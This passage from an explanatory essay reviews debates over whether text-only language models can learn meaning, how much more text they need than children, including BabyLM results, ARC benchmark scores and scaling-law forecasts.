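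Their first theorem shows that the learner can succeed in what they call a strongly transparent language, where an expression has the same value wherever it can occur, as in arithmetic without variables. The learner can go through all possible strings in a fixed order, ask whether each one equals the target, and store the position of the first match. "2+6" and "5+3" both match "8", and neither matches anything earlier in the order, so the learner stores the same number for both. The search always ends because every expression equals itself.

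The second theorem concerns languages where an expression's value depends on its context. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of such languages, each with its own hidden number M, which may be infinite. Every program in a language contains a number n and a function that checks whether n < M. The learner has to work out when this function has the same value as "True".

Suppose the learner asks about every n up to 1,000 and the oracle answers "the same" each time. M could be infinite, or it could be 1,001. The answers are identical in both cases, so the learner stores identical representations. But when n is 1,001, the function is true if M is infinite and false if M is 1,001, so the learner must be wrong about one of the two languages. However many questions it asks, there is a finite M just larger than the largest n it has tried, so no method works for the whole family.

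Merrill and colleagues took this as support for Bender and Koller, though they made no strong claim about natural language. The theorem is weaker support than it sounds. A learner that could run the programs and see what they print would be no better off after 1,000 trials, so the theorem doesn't identify anything that grounding provides and text lacks. The difficulty also depends on M having no upper limit. Merrill and colleagues point out that if the numbers are bounded, the learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for numbers up to a million. Their definition also allows no mistakes, and people don't meet that standard either.

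### Whether meaning requires a link to things

Steven Piantadosi, a psychologist, and Felix Hill, a researcher at DeepMind, rejected the idea that words get their meaning from the things they refer to. They pointed out that people understand "justice", which has no visible object, and "aphid-sized accordion", which describes something that doesn't exist. They also argued that a postage stamp could be made of clear glass, be larger than a house, or be a scent that intelligent ants leave on their letters. Roughly, it is a stamp because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered.

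On this view, called conceptual role theory, a concept's meaning lies mainly in its relations to other concepts. Text can carry information about these relations because people's concepts shaped it, just as the moon's movements carry information about gravity. Piantadosi and Hill did not claim that models have complete human concepts. O lacks some of what people know about coconuts, such as how they look. But people long ago lacked some of what chemists now know about water, and their word "water" still meant something.

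These examples count against the view that a word's meaning is the object it refers to, but Bender and Koller's definition was broader. An intent can concern an abstract or hypothetical world, so their definition covers both "justice" and the tiny accordion. The two sides disagree about whether relations among concepts already count as meaning before anything connects them to a speaker's purposes. Bender and Koller had already argued that equating meaning with relations inside language ignores what language is for. Piantadosi and Hill replied that large models probably have limited intentions, since the models' internal states represent the situation and may implicitly weigh the effects of a sentence. In 2022 they had only indirect evidence for this.

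The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and Linzen, himself a critic of scaling in 2020, offered a different defence in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023). They asked readers to imagine ants whose trail in the sand happens to spell out "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The trail doesn't refer to anybody. But when a student called Luke, who knows of the mathematician Peano only from reading that one sentence, texts it to a friend, he says something about Peano. Luke has never met Peano, and his only real belief about him is false, because it was Gödel who proved the result. The name still refers to Peano when Luke uses it, because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to the man himself. In the same way, someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still use "elm" to talk about elms.

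If a language model belongs to that community, its words refer too. Mandelkern and Linzen thought this plausible but did not claim to have proved it. One objection is that a word refers to Peano only if the speaker intends it to, and a model may have no intentions. They also noted that Bender and Koller asked a different question, whether a model can *learn* the connection between words and the world. Both pairs could be right, since the octopus's word "coconut" might refer to coconuts even if the octopus could not pick one out.

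The Stanford linguist Christopher Potts objected to ruling out understanding in advance. In an essay of October 2020, which Luohan Academy's *Chris Potts* quotes, he wrote that "we have no reason to think that language models cannot" achieve it. Potts and several colleagues developed the point in a chapter of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), where they distinguished three views of what understanding is:

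- Internalism: words call up the right internal representations.
- Referentialism: the listener is in a position to know what would make a sentence true.
- Pragmatism: the listener is disposed to use language in the right way, whatever goes on inside.

They read the octopus test as a mixture of referentialism and pragmatism, in which O's inability to refer eventually shows up as bad behaviour. They found no easy reason, on any of the three views, to think that a model couldn't come to understand. But the models they had in mind could also train on images, sound and sensor readings. If a model receives only language, they wrote, its capacity to learn to refer "might be fundamentally limited". Their view of models trained only on text was therefore closer to Bender and Koller's than their conclusion suggests.

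Researchers were still divided in 2022. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a survey of language-technology researchers that year in which about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

### Colour and space in models trained on text

Ellie Pavlick, who co-wrote the HANS paper with McCoy and Linzen, argued that researchers should examine what models have learned instead of relying on thought experiments. She had already taken part in such a study, *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021). It tested whether BERT, RoBERTa and a similar model called ELECTRA had learned how colours are related without ever having seen one.

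They took their colour data from a survey in which 51 people had named 330 colour samples. They placed the 18 most common names in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space where the distance between two colours reflects how different they look. They also ran sentences containing each name through the models and recorded the name's internal vector, the list of numbers a model uses to represent a word. Some sentences came from the web. Others followed fixed patterns, such as "the skirt is red", so that every colour appeared in the same contexts.

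Abdou and colleagues then checked whether words with similar vectors stand for colours that look alike, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. With web sentences, the correlation was 0.26 for BERT's best layer and averaged 0.20 across its layers. A correlation of 0.26 means roughly that if you pick a colour, say violet, and two others, the one whose vector is closer to violet's is also the one that looks more like violet 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When they shuffled the positions of the colours, the correlation was no longer statistically significant.

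The models had therefore learned a little about how colours look. They correctly placed violet near purple and lavender and far from olive and grey, but the order within each group of similar colours was unreliable. Word vectors from fastText, an older program that gives each word the same vector in every sentence, scored 0.23, so a far simpler method captured most of what BERT had learned about colour. Larger models did do better than small ones, as three small versions of BERT scored only between 0.08 and 0.11.

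A second test gave more impressive figures, but they are weaker evidence. Abdou and colleagues fitted a formula to convert the vectors for a colour sample's names into the sample's position in colour space. With BERT's vectors, the formula explained 76 percentage points more of the variation than a control with scrambled colours. But they had only 18 words, and each vector contains many more than 18 numbers, so the formula could match each word to almost any position even if the vectors contained no information about colour. Simple counts of neighbouring words scored between 70 and 72 points on the same test.

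Some evidence also supports the toehold. Piantadosi and Hill cite work by Roma Patel and Pavlick in which a few grounded examples were enough for language models to align their own concepts with real ones. According to *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025), these concepts included spatial directions, so a text-only model could reason about "left" and "right" when navigating. This is much like Michael's octopus coming ashore, though a direction described in a prompt is still text.

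Recent studies find the same mixture of success and weakness. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* reports that sensory cues in a prompt can shift a text-only model's representations towards those of models trained on sensory data. It also describes another 2025 study, in which language models rated words much as people do on abstract qualities but less so on sensory and motor ones, as Bisk and colleagues would have expected. *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (2026) reports a similar finding, summed up in its title. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports that models also anchor abstract concepts differently from people, which is a problem for defenders who argued that text is enough to learn words like "justice".

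*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) compares what text contains to a codebook. A model can learn from text which entries are similar and how they combine, but not their perceptual content. The comparison describes the colour results well, but it leaves out the possibility that the relations could be detailed enough for a model to learn the perceptual content from a handful of examples.

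### Failed predictions and the definition of meaning

The forecast about arithmetic was wrong, and the one about the bear was mostly wrong, since GPT-3 could produce usable advice with some help. Both mistakes came from treating a missing connection to the world as a limit on what a model could write. That inference was doubtful even in 2020, because Bender and Koller had conceded that text contains indirect evidence about what lies outside it. The photograph test still holds for a model with no access to pictures, but nobody had disputed that. A fair trial of the Java example would need training code stripped of every trace of what programs do when they run.

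The definitional claim has survived because no result could have refuted it. If learning a meaning requires contact with speakers' intents outside the text, then a text-only model can't learn one, even if its replies to A are always perfect. If relations among concepts count as part of meaning, then BERT had already learned a little about "violet". Researchers can reasonably choose either definition. Bender and Koller's choice gave them good grounds for objecting when colleagues wrote that BERT "understands", but not for predicting which tasks a larger model would fail.

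Newer systems can't settle the question, because most of them learn from more than text. Bender and Koller expected that captioned pictures would let a model learn some meaning. A model that runs programs and learns from the results also gets the inputs and outputs that their Java test left out. Human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers, carries information about what speakers want, and so about their intents. Potts told Luohan Academy that this kind of training "takes us way beyond self-supervision". Even if a system trained in all three ways understood everything it read, that would not refute Bender and Koller's argument about text alone.

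The amount of extra training is more informative. Luohan Academy reports that even small amounts of human feedback seem to be extremely powerful. If pretraining had taught a model nothing about meaning, that small amount of feedback would have had to teach it almost everything. It is much more plausible that the model had already learned most of the structure from text, and that the feedback worked like A's demonstration of light and dark on the beach.

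## How much text a model needs compared with a child

Linzen objected to the amount of text models were trained on, whereas Bender and Koller's argument, published two months later, applies to any amount. Children learn a language from tens of millions of words, while the models at the top of the leaderboards had trained on billions. Linzen's goal was human-like learning rather than usefulness, so he allowed that the existing leaderboards might help an engineer looking for a ready-made model to plug into a larger system.

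### Counting the words

Linzen's estimate for people starts from recordings of an MIT professor's child, which captured about eight million words that the child heard or spoke between the ages of 9 and 24 months. That is 6.4 million a year, or about 115 million by the age of 18. Children in poorer Western families hear about 3 million a year, or 54 million by the same age. Linzen settled on fewer than 100 million words before adulthood, although the professor's child, at a constant rate, would pass that total at about 15. In one comparison he used 50 million.

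Other estimates differ. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites research in which children handle syntax much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing roughly 50 million words, or 10 million a year. In the other direction, Linzen noted that the Tsimane of Bolivia spend about a fifteenth as much time per hour speaking to their children as highly educated American families do, although this leaves out speech that the children overhear. The human figure could therefore be wrong by a factor of three or more, but that error is small compared with the gap between children and models.

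Linzen often had to estimate the models' word counts from file sizes. He assumed that an average English word has 4.7 letters followed by a space or punctuation mark, so a word takes up 5.7 bytes on average. T5's 750 gigabytes then come to about 130 billion words. The table also includes GPT-3, which appeared the same month as his paper, with each of its 300 billion tokens counted as three quarters of a word.

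| Model | Date | Pretraining text (words) | Multiple of 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | October 2018 | 3.3 billion | 33 |
| XLNet | June 2019 | 13 billion | 130 |
| RoBERTa | July 2019 | 28 billion | 280 |
| T5 | October 2019 | 130 billion | 1,300 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | about 225 billion | about 2,250 |

For a child who hears 50 million words, every number in the last column doubles. The amount of training text grew about fortyfold in the year between BERT and T5, so the gap between models and children was widening quickly.

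### What the leaderboards rewarded

SuperGLUE ranks models by score, regardless of how much text each was trained on. If someone had invented a design that scored 75 after training on 50 million words, it would have ranked far below T5. The ranking would not have shown which of the two designs learned more from the same text, so other researchers would have copied T5.

Linzen worried that large Transformers might work well only with far more text than a person ever encounters. If so, a field that kept choosing the top-scoring design would be exploring the wrong designs for human-like learning. He mentioned neural networks with explicit symbolic structure as one alternative, since they are harder to scale up but do well on small datasets. He was right that the existing leaderboards couldn't rule out his worry. To test it, he proposed giving every model the same modest training text, with some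 leaderboards set below 100 million words, and testing separately in several languages. This also had a practical purpose, since many languages have little written text and a model as efficient as a Tsimane child could learn far more of them.

The usual objection to comparing word counts was that children also see the world and act in it, so the counts aren't comparable. Linzen had seen people raise this against work by van Schijndel and colleagues that compared corpus sizes. He agreed that children learn from more than words, but he doubted that any plausible amount of seeing and doing could make up the difference between 50 million words and 130 billion. He wanted researchers to test this by training models on pictures as well as text. His doubt was reasonable, but the ratio alone can't support it, because nobody knows how many words a year of watching people handle everyday objects is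 worth.

### The number of examples a new task takes

People also pick up new tasks from very few examples. In *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence*, Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2019) tested how many BERT needed by fine-tuning it on growing numbers of examples from MultiNLI and from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. On both, BERT needed about 40,000 examples to get close to its best performance. Pretraining certainly helped, since a Transformer of the same design without it scored 14.9 on SQuAD after training on the whole set, compared with 86.5 for BERT. But a system that already knew English would be expected to need fewer than 40,000 examples.

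An ordinary test score, taken at the end of training, doesn't show how quickly a model got there. Yogatama and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, therefore proposed a measure called codelength. Imagine that Alice has a list of questions with their answers, and Bob has only the questions. Alice sends the answers one at a time. After each one, both of them train identical copies of a model on all the answers so far, and Alice then needs to send only as much information as the model's next prediction lacks. For a task with K possible answers and N examples, the total in bits is:

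codelength = log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, training on examples 1 to i − 1), summed from i = 2 to N

Here xᵢ is a question, yᵢ is its answer and p is the probability the model gave that answer. Take a yes-or-no task with four examples. The first answer always costs one bit. A fast learner gives the right answers to the other three probabilities of 0.8, 0.95 and 0.95, for a total of 1.47 bits. A slower one gives them 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95, for a total of 2.40. Both finish at 0.95 and would look equally good in a test at the end. (In practice, retraining after every example would cost too much, so Yogatama and colleagues did it after batches of thousands.)

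Codelength did show an improvement that the usual score missed. Training BERT first on related tasks, such as other sets of questions, barely raised its final SQuAD score, from 86.5 to 87.1, but cut its codelength from 102.4 to 31.7 thousand bits. Much of that reduction came from the first batch, which the model could now predict before seeing any SQuAD examples.

What BERT learned from one dataset also transferred poorly to others. The version that scored 86.5 on SQuAD scored 35.6 on TriviaQA's questions and 56.2 on a third set. Training it next on a different task quickly spoiled its performance on SQuAD, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, although training on all the tasks together from the start mostly avoided this. Yogatama and colleagues still expected progress in models that generate text to drive progress towards general linguistic intelligence, and wrote that a perfect language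 model should be able to do any language task posed as a question.

GPT-3 confirmed them the following year. Brown and colleagues typically put 10 to 100 examples of a task in its prompt. These examples didn't change the model's parameters, so learning one task could not make it forget another.

This answered only part of Linzen's objection. Brown and colleagues cited his paper when they conceded that GPT-3 was still inefficient in pretraining, and they thought the fairest comparison with a person gave the model one example, or sometimes none. GPT-3 may have learned to use an invented word from its definition in the prompt, but it must have learned to translate French during pretraining. A person given two examples of a brave act also brings years of language to the task, so some preparation is fair, but GPT-3's pretraining contained as much language as more than two thousand childhoods.

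### Training on a child's ration

Linzen's proposal for a standard, human-sized training text became the BabyLM Challenge, a contest that began in 2023 and that he helps organise. The main track limits the training text to 100 million words, and a second track limits it to 10 million. Alex Warstadt and his co-organisers wrote in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), their report on the first round, that large language models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times more text than children and still do worse than people on many tests.

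BLiMP, the contest's main grammar test, consists of 67,000 pairs of nearly identical sentences, one correct and one not. A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The best result that Bazin and colleagues found came from GPT-BERT, which learns both to predict the next word, like GPT, and to fill in missing words, like BERT. GPT-BERT won both text tracks in 2024, according to The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge*.

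| Learner | Words of text | BLiMP (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | 81 |
| GPT-2's design | 100 million | 75 |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86 |
| Individual people | | about 90 |
| Majority vote of people | | 96 |

GPT-BERT did better with 10 million words than GPT-2's design did with 100 million. So design matters a good deal when text is scarce, as Linzen had suspected. But GPT-BERT is still a Transformer, the kind of model he feared might need far more text than a person does. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the contest's models matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama on BLiMP, but fell well short of both Llama and people on GLUE, a collection of broader language tasks.

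The remaining grammar errors are also spread unevenly. Bazin and colleagues describe a harder test built around constructions that children rarely hear, on which a GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 65%. It did hardly better than chance on forming questions, and increasing the training text from 10 to 50 million words didn't help. Linguists in Noam Chomsky's tradition argue that children must be born with some knowledge of grammar, because what they hear is too sparse to teach it. Several researchers have said that language models refute this argument, but Bazin and colleagues disagree because the models that do well have had far more text than any child. They add that the results don't prove Chomsky right either.

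A related result gives more support to Linzen's view that better designs could replace some of the data. In 2020, Warstadt and other colleagues found that models generally relied more on superficial rules than on grammatical ones unless they had been pretrained on about 30 billion words. The winner of the first BabyLM main track relied slightly more on grammatical rules after training on 100 million words. Most of the other entries, including the winner of the 10-million-word track, relied more on superficial ones.

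The contest's word limits understate how much text most models process, because they go through it several times. A model that makes ten passes over 100 million words processes a billion, while a child hears each sentence once. In 2024 more passes led to better scores, so the next year the organisers capped the total, counting repeats, at a billion words. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the rules still don't limit computation, so an entrant can use more of it on each word.

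Text written by other models is a bigger loophole. *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) describes the entry that led the new multilingual track when it was submitted. It was trained on English texts that a large language model had summarised and translated into Dutch and Chinese. This and two other changes raised the score by 11 points over the baseline. The method is a sensible way to build a small model, but the limit doesn't count the text the large model needed to learn to translate, which was presumably a great deal. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much a model could learn from only as much language as a child receives.

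Linzen suggested testing what pictures add, and the attempts so far have gone badly. BabyLM had a track in which half the text came with images. No entry beat the organisers' baselines in 2024, and neither did the only entry in 2025. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) announced that it would no longer be a separate track in 2026. These results don't show that seeing is useless for learning language. Entrants had to use image features that another program had already extracted, which may have held their models back, and captioned photographs are a poor substitute for being in a room with a parent.

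Even the content of the text seems to affect models less than expected if they learned as children do. GPT-2 models got the same BLiMP score whether they were trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children or on the same amount of Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that models and children learn differently.

Charpentier and colleagues looked into testing the contest's models with zero-shot prompts instead of fine-tuning them, and concluded that training on so little text does not produce a robust version of GPT-3's ability to learn from a prompt. They cite earlier research in which the internal mechanism for this ability formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, about 19 to 38 times Linzen's ceiling for a person. Models seem to need a great deal of text to gain the ability, which is close to what Linzen feared, though this evidence covers only one ability and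 the designs people have tried so far.

### Trillions of words, and the supply of text

The largest training sets have kept growing. According to an estimate on the BabyLM Challenge website, Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model, trained on more than 10,000 words for every one that a 13-year-old has heard. Bazin and colleagues write that current models typically train on trillions of words. Each trillion is 10,000 times Linzen's 100 million, so the gap he complained of in 2020 is now at least several times wider.

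Sample efficiency has also become a practical problem for developers who rely on adding more text. In the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop*, Jannek Ulm, Kevin Du and Vésteinn Snæbjarnarson mention concerns that the supply of text may soon reach its limits. They tried generating extra text with a better and a worse model, favouring the words on which the better one differed from the worse. Both models had trained on the same 100 million words, so unlike Edman and Fraser's translations, the new text contained nothing learned from a larger collection. Methods of this kind would help these developers as well as researchers interested in how children learn, since a design that learns more from 100 million words might also learn more from a trillion. BabyLM has not yet shown that its winning designs keep their advantage at that size.

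### Chollet's definition and the ARC puzzles

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, made a broader version of Linzen's complaint in November 2019. In "On the Measure of Intelligence", he argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can give a system as much skill as they like with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it had. Suppose two programs with the same built-in knowledge reach the same level at chess, one after a thousand games and the other after ten million. They would have the same chess rating, but by Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent.

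The paper came with a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a rule turns the first grid into the second. For example, the largest shape might turn red while the others stay the same. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Since every puzzle has its own rule, memorising old answers should help little.

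ARC measures only part of intelligence as Chollet defined it. *PotARCin* (2026), a study of whether solvers can reuse the rules they find, explains that the "experience" in an ARC puzzle is its handful of demonstrations. The score does not count the years of text, code and practice puzzles that came before. An ARC result is therefore much more like GPT-3's few-shot scores than like Linzen's comparison with children.

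### ARC scores from GPT-3 to GPT-6.2

ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, runs the tests. It now calls the original puzzles ARC-AGI-1 and has added two harder versions. ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, replaces the grids with small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. Most of these figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The early ones are from Chollet's December 2024 statement, which Willison (2024) reproduces, and the 2025 figure is from ARC Prize's review of that year.

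| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) | ARC-AGI-3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0 | | |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5 | | |
| December 2024 | o3, preview | 75.7 to 87.5 | | |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | | 37.6 | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.8 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5 | 95.0 | 99.95 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100 |

For comparison, ARC Prize has put the average person's score on ARC-AGI-2 at about 60%, though *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that it isn't clear which puzzles that figure covers.

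The first two rows support the critics, because four years of larger models and more text raised the score by only five points. OpenAI's o3 then scored much higher by doing far more computation on each puzzle. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* states that o3 had also trained on ARC's public practice puzzles, so its training covered the format but not the hidden test puzzles. GPT-6.2's score of 95.8% shows that these systems can learn a rule from a few examples, and more reliably than most people, which leaves little support for the old claim that they need thousands.

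It is harder to say how efficient this is. ARC Prize reports the cost of each run as a key measure of efficiency, and by that measure progress has been very fast. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) estimates that o3 cost $200 per puzzle at its lower setting and $20,000 at its higher one. A year later, Claude Opus 4.5 solved over a third of the harder puzzles at $2.20 each, and GPT-5.2 solved 52.9% of them at $1.90, less than the $5 per puzzle that human participants received on top of an attendance fee. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), systems with similar accuracy have differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency, so accuracy alone is a bad guide. But dollars per puzzle measure computation during the test, while Chollet's definition is about prior knowledge and experience. A system could become very cheap to run however much text it was trained on.

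ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to the definition because it measures a player's experience of a game by counting moves. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play, and took the median number of moves among those who finished each level. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model used fewer moves than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The organisers had expected people to keep needing fewer moves even after machines could finish the games. At least in these games, the best models now need less experience of a new task than people do.

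That run cost $17,332. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 per attempt at a game, before bonuses, so the same money would have paid for more than 1,300 human attempts. The result also depended on the software connecting the model to the game. Astra scored up to 99.9% when it could carry its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, but no more than 62.7% when it could keep only the notes it wrote.

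A model can score high on the grid puzzles and still do badly at the games. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both score 96.5% on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and differ by about two points on ARC-AGI-2. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, they score 2.6% and 72.4%, though differences in the software connecting the models to the games might explain part of the gap. ARC Prize does not call Astra's result general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people have to learn.

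None of these tests accounts for how much text a model was pretrained on, so the results don't change Linzen's comparison. Astra can learn an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than a person, but models of its generation have typically been pretrained on trillions of words.

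## Predictions that larger models would bring diminishing returns

Before raising this objection, Linzen had helped forecast in 2019 that more text would improve a model's grammar too slowly to bring it near perfection. Two other groups published similar forecasts between May 2019 and July 2020. Each group plotted existing models' scores against the text or computation used to train them, extended the trend to a target score, and concluded that current methods would need an unrealistic amount of text or computation to reach it. In January 2020, researchers at OpenAI published a trend of their own but took it as a reason to build bigger models.

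### How fast the loss falls

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers of very different sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, on anything from 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. They fitted a power law to the loss on pages held back from training:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

C is the computation used in training and C₀ is a constant. The formula applies when the developer has divided the computation between model size and training text in the best way. Using ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a fall of about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the computation, or about a million times as much.

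| Computation multiplied by | Loss falls by |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4% |
| 10 | 10.9% |
| 100 | 20.6% |
| 1,000 | 29.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 49.9% |

The law held over eight orders of magnitude of computation, with no sign of levelling off at the largest scale. Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for the number of parameters and the amount of text. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%, and doubling the text cut it by about 6%, as long as the other was plentiful. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's design, which has 48 narrower layers.

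Returns diminish much more sharply when only the parameters or only the text increases than when both increase together. A large model with too little text starts to memorise it, and a small model soon stops benefiting from more text. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" estimated that a model eight times larger needs about five times as much text to avoid a penalty.

### One curve and two readings

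Kaplan and colleagues wrote that power laws mean "diminishing returns with increasing scale", and that larger models "will continue to perform better". Both follow from the formula. If a model has a loss of 3.0, three successive tenfold increases in computation bring it down to 2.67, 2.38 and 2.12. Each step takes ten times as much computation as the last and lowers the loss by slightly less, but a developer can predict the reduction before training the model.

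How small the gains look depends partly on the units. The first of those steps lowers the loss by 11% but lowers the perplexity by 28%, from 20 to about 14.5. The loss also has a floor above zero, because nobody can predict every word that people write. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the distance from this floor might be a more meaningful measure. If the floor were 1.7, lowering the loss from 2.0 to 1.8 would cut it by only 10% but remove two thirds of the avoidable loss.

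Average loss can also hide large changes in what a model can do. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to 99%. Its loss on those tokens falls from 4.61 to 0.01, but its average loss falls by less than 0.0005, too little to notice on a graph. Kaplan and colleagues compared this to economic growth, which looks smooth in total and doesn't show the particular inventions behind it. They left open whether a lower loss would mean better results on useful tasks. Four months later, GPT-3's jump in accuracy on two-digit addition showed that it sometimes does.

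### Where the power law had to fail

Kaplan and colleagues also worked out that their laws could not all hold forever. For a tenfold increase in computation, they recommended making the model about five times larger but using only about twice as much text. Because the text would grow so slowly, the loss predicted by their law for computation would eventually fall below the minimum set by their law for text.

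They put the conflict at roughly a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and 10,000 petaflop-days, give or take a factor of ten. (A petaflop-day is 10^15 operations per second for one day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations.) They guessed that Transformers might reach their best possible performance there, having extracted all the reliable information in text.

GPT-3 came close to that point within months. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens make 3.1 × 10^23 operations, or about 3,600 petaflop-days. The loss was still falling almost as predicted. In 2022, DeepMind found that the recommended balance between model size and training text was wrong, and that text should grow about as fast as parameters. Its Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters, beat an earlier model with 280 billion that had used the same computation.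 Kaplan and colleagues had written that "big models may be more important than big data", so the proponents of scaling had also extrapolated wrongly. Correcting the error reduced the computation needed for further progress.

### Grammar and the need for trillions of tokens

The forecast Linzen helped make was about the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. In *Quantity doesn't buy quality syntax with neural language models*, van Schijndel, Mueller and Linzen (2019) trained 125 LSTMs, combining five network sizes, five amounts of Wikipedia text from 2 million to 80 million words, and five samples of each amount. They tested the networks' grammar much as BLiMP does, with pairs such as "the author has books" and "the author have books".

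Networks trained on at least 10 million words were almost always right on simple sentences. They did much worse on "the movies the security guard has are good", where "has" must agree with "guard" and not with "movies", and accuracy on such sentences levelled off at around 70%. They also had trouble with "the authors laugh and have books", although no other noun separates the subject from the second verb. Larger networks did better only up to 400 units per layer. More training text brought clear gains from 2 to 10 million words and from 20 to 40 million, but none from 10 to 20 million or from 40 to 80 million.

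To estimate how much text would be enough, van Schijndel and colleagues took the share of errors that one doubling of the text had removed and assumed that every later doubling would remove the same share. Suppose a network trained on 80 million tokens gets 20% of items wrong, and each doubling removes 40% of its errors. These inputs are illustrative. After n doublings the error is 20% × 0.6ⁿ, and it reaches 0.01% when

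n = log(0.0001 / 0.2) / log(0.6) ≈ 14.88

That is about 15 doublings, and 80 million × 2^14.88 comes to 2.4 trillion tokens. The answer depends heavily on the assumed share:

| Errors removed by each doubling | Doublings needed | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.0 | 160 billion |
| 40% | 14.9 | 2.4 trillion |
| 30% | 21.3 | 210 trillion |
| 20% | 34.1 | 1.4 × 10^18 |

Van Schijndel and colleagues based their conservative estimate on the doubling from 20 to 40 million tokens, which had removed more errors than any other increase after the first. They concluded that a model would need at least 10 billion tokens to match people on each remaining construction, and that reaching 99.99% accuracy on most of them would take trillions, which they called "an impractically large amount".

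Their appendix gives far larger estimates than their conclusion. To reach 99.99% accuracy, two of the eleven constructions would need about 700 billion tokens, and the other nine would need at least 3 × 10^17. The estimates also depended on which doubling of the training data they extrapolated from. One construction would need 10 billion tokens to reach the human level based on the results at 20 and 40 million tokens, but 4 × 10^78 based on those at 10 and 20 million. The estimates give good reason to think that small LSTMs learn grammar slowly, but they are too unstable to show how much text would be enough.

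The word "impractically" has held up worst, because developers now routinely train on trillions of words. There was also less reason to apply the estimate to Transformers, since Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs matched them on tokens near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones. Van Schijndel and colleagues did compare their networks with BERT and GPT-2's predecessor, GPT, which did no better in seven of ten conditions despite far more training text. But the comparison relied on another researcher's slightly different test, which showed BERT only the words before the verb, although BERT had been trained using the words on both sides. Van Schijndel and colleagues acknowledged that BERT had done much better on a test that showed it both sides.

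### Adding text to a model of fixed size

In *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020) seemed to confirm the forecast with a wider set of grammar tests. They trained four kinds of neural network, and a simple word-counting model for comparison, on 1 to 42 million tokens of news, then tested each one on 34 groups of sentences. A typical item checks whether the model gives "found" a lower probability in "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home", where people tend to stumble, than in the same sentence beginning "The child who was kicked".

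Model design affected the scores more than the amount of training text did. A network trained on sentences together with their grammatical structure did as well as a plain network trained on about a hundred times more text. Models with lower perplexity weren't reliably better at grammar, which supports critics who doubted that the loss was the right thing to measure.

Hu and colleagues also trained GPT-2's smallest design on 14 and 42 million tokens. Both versions did about as well as OpenAI's small GPT-2, which had trained on more than a hundred times as much text. They took this as a sign of diminishing returns, but noted that the comparison was flawed because their versions used OpenAI's vocabulary of word parts, which OpenAI had derived from the larger collection of text. Scores dropped sharply when they used whole words instead.

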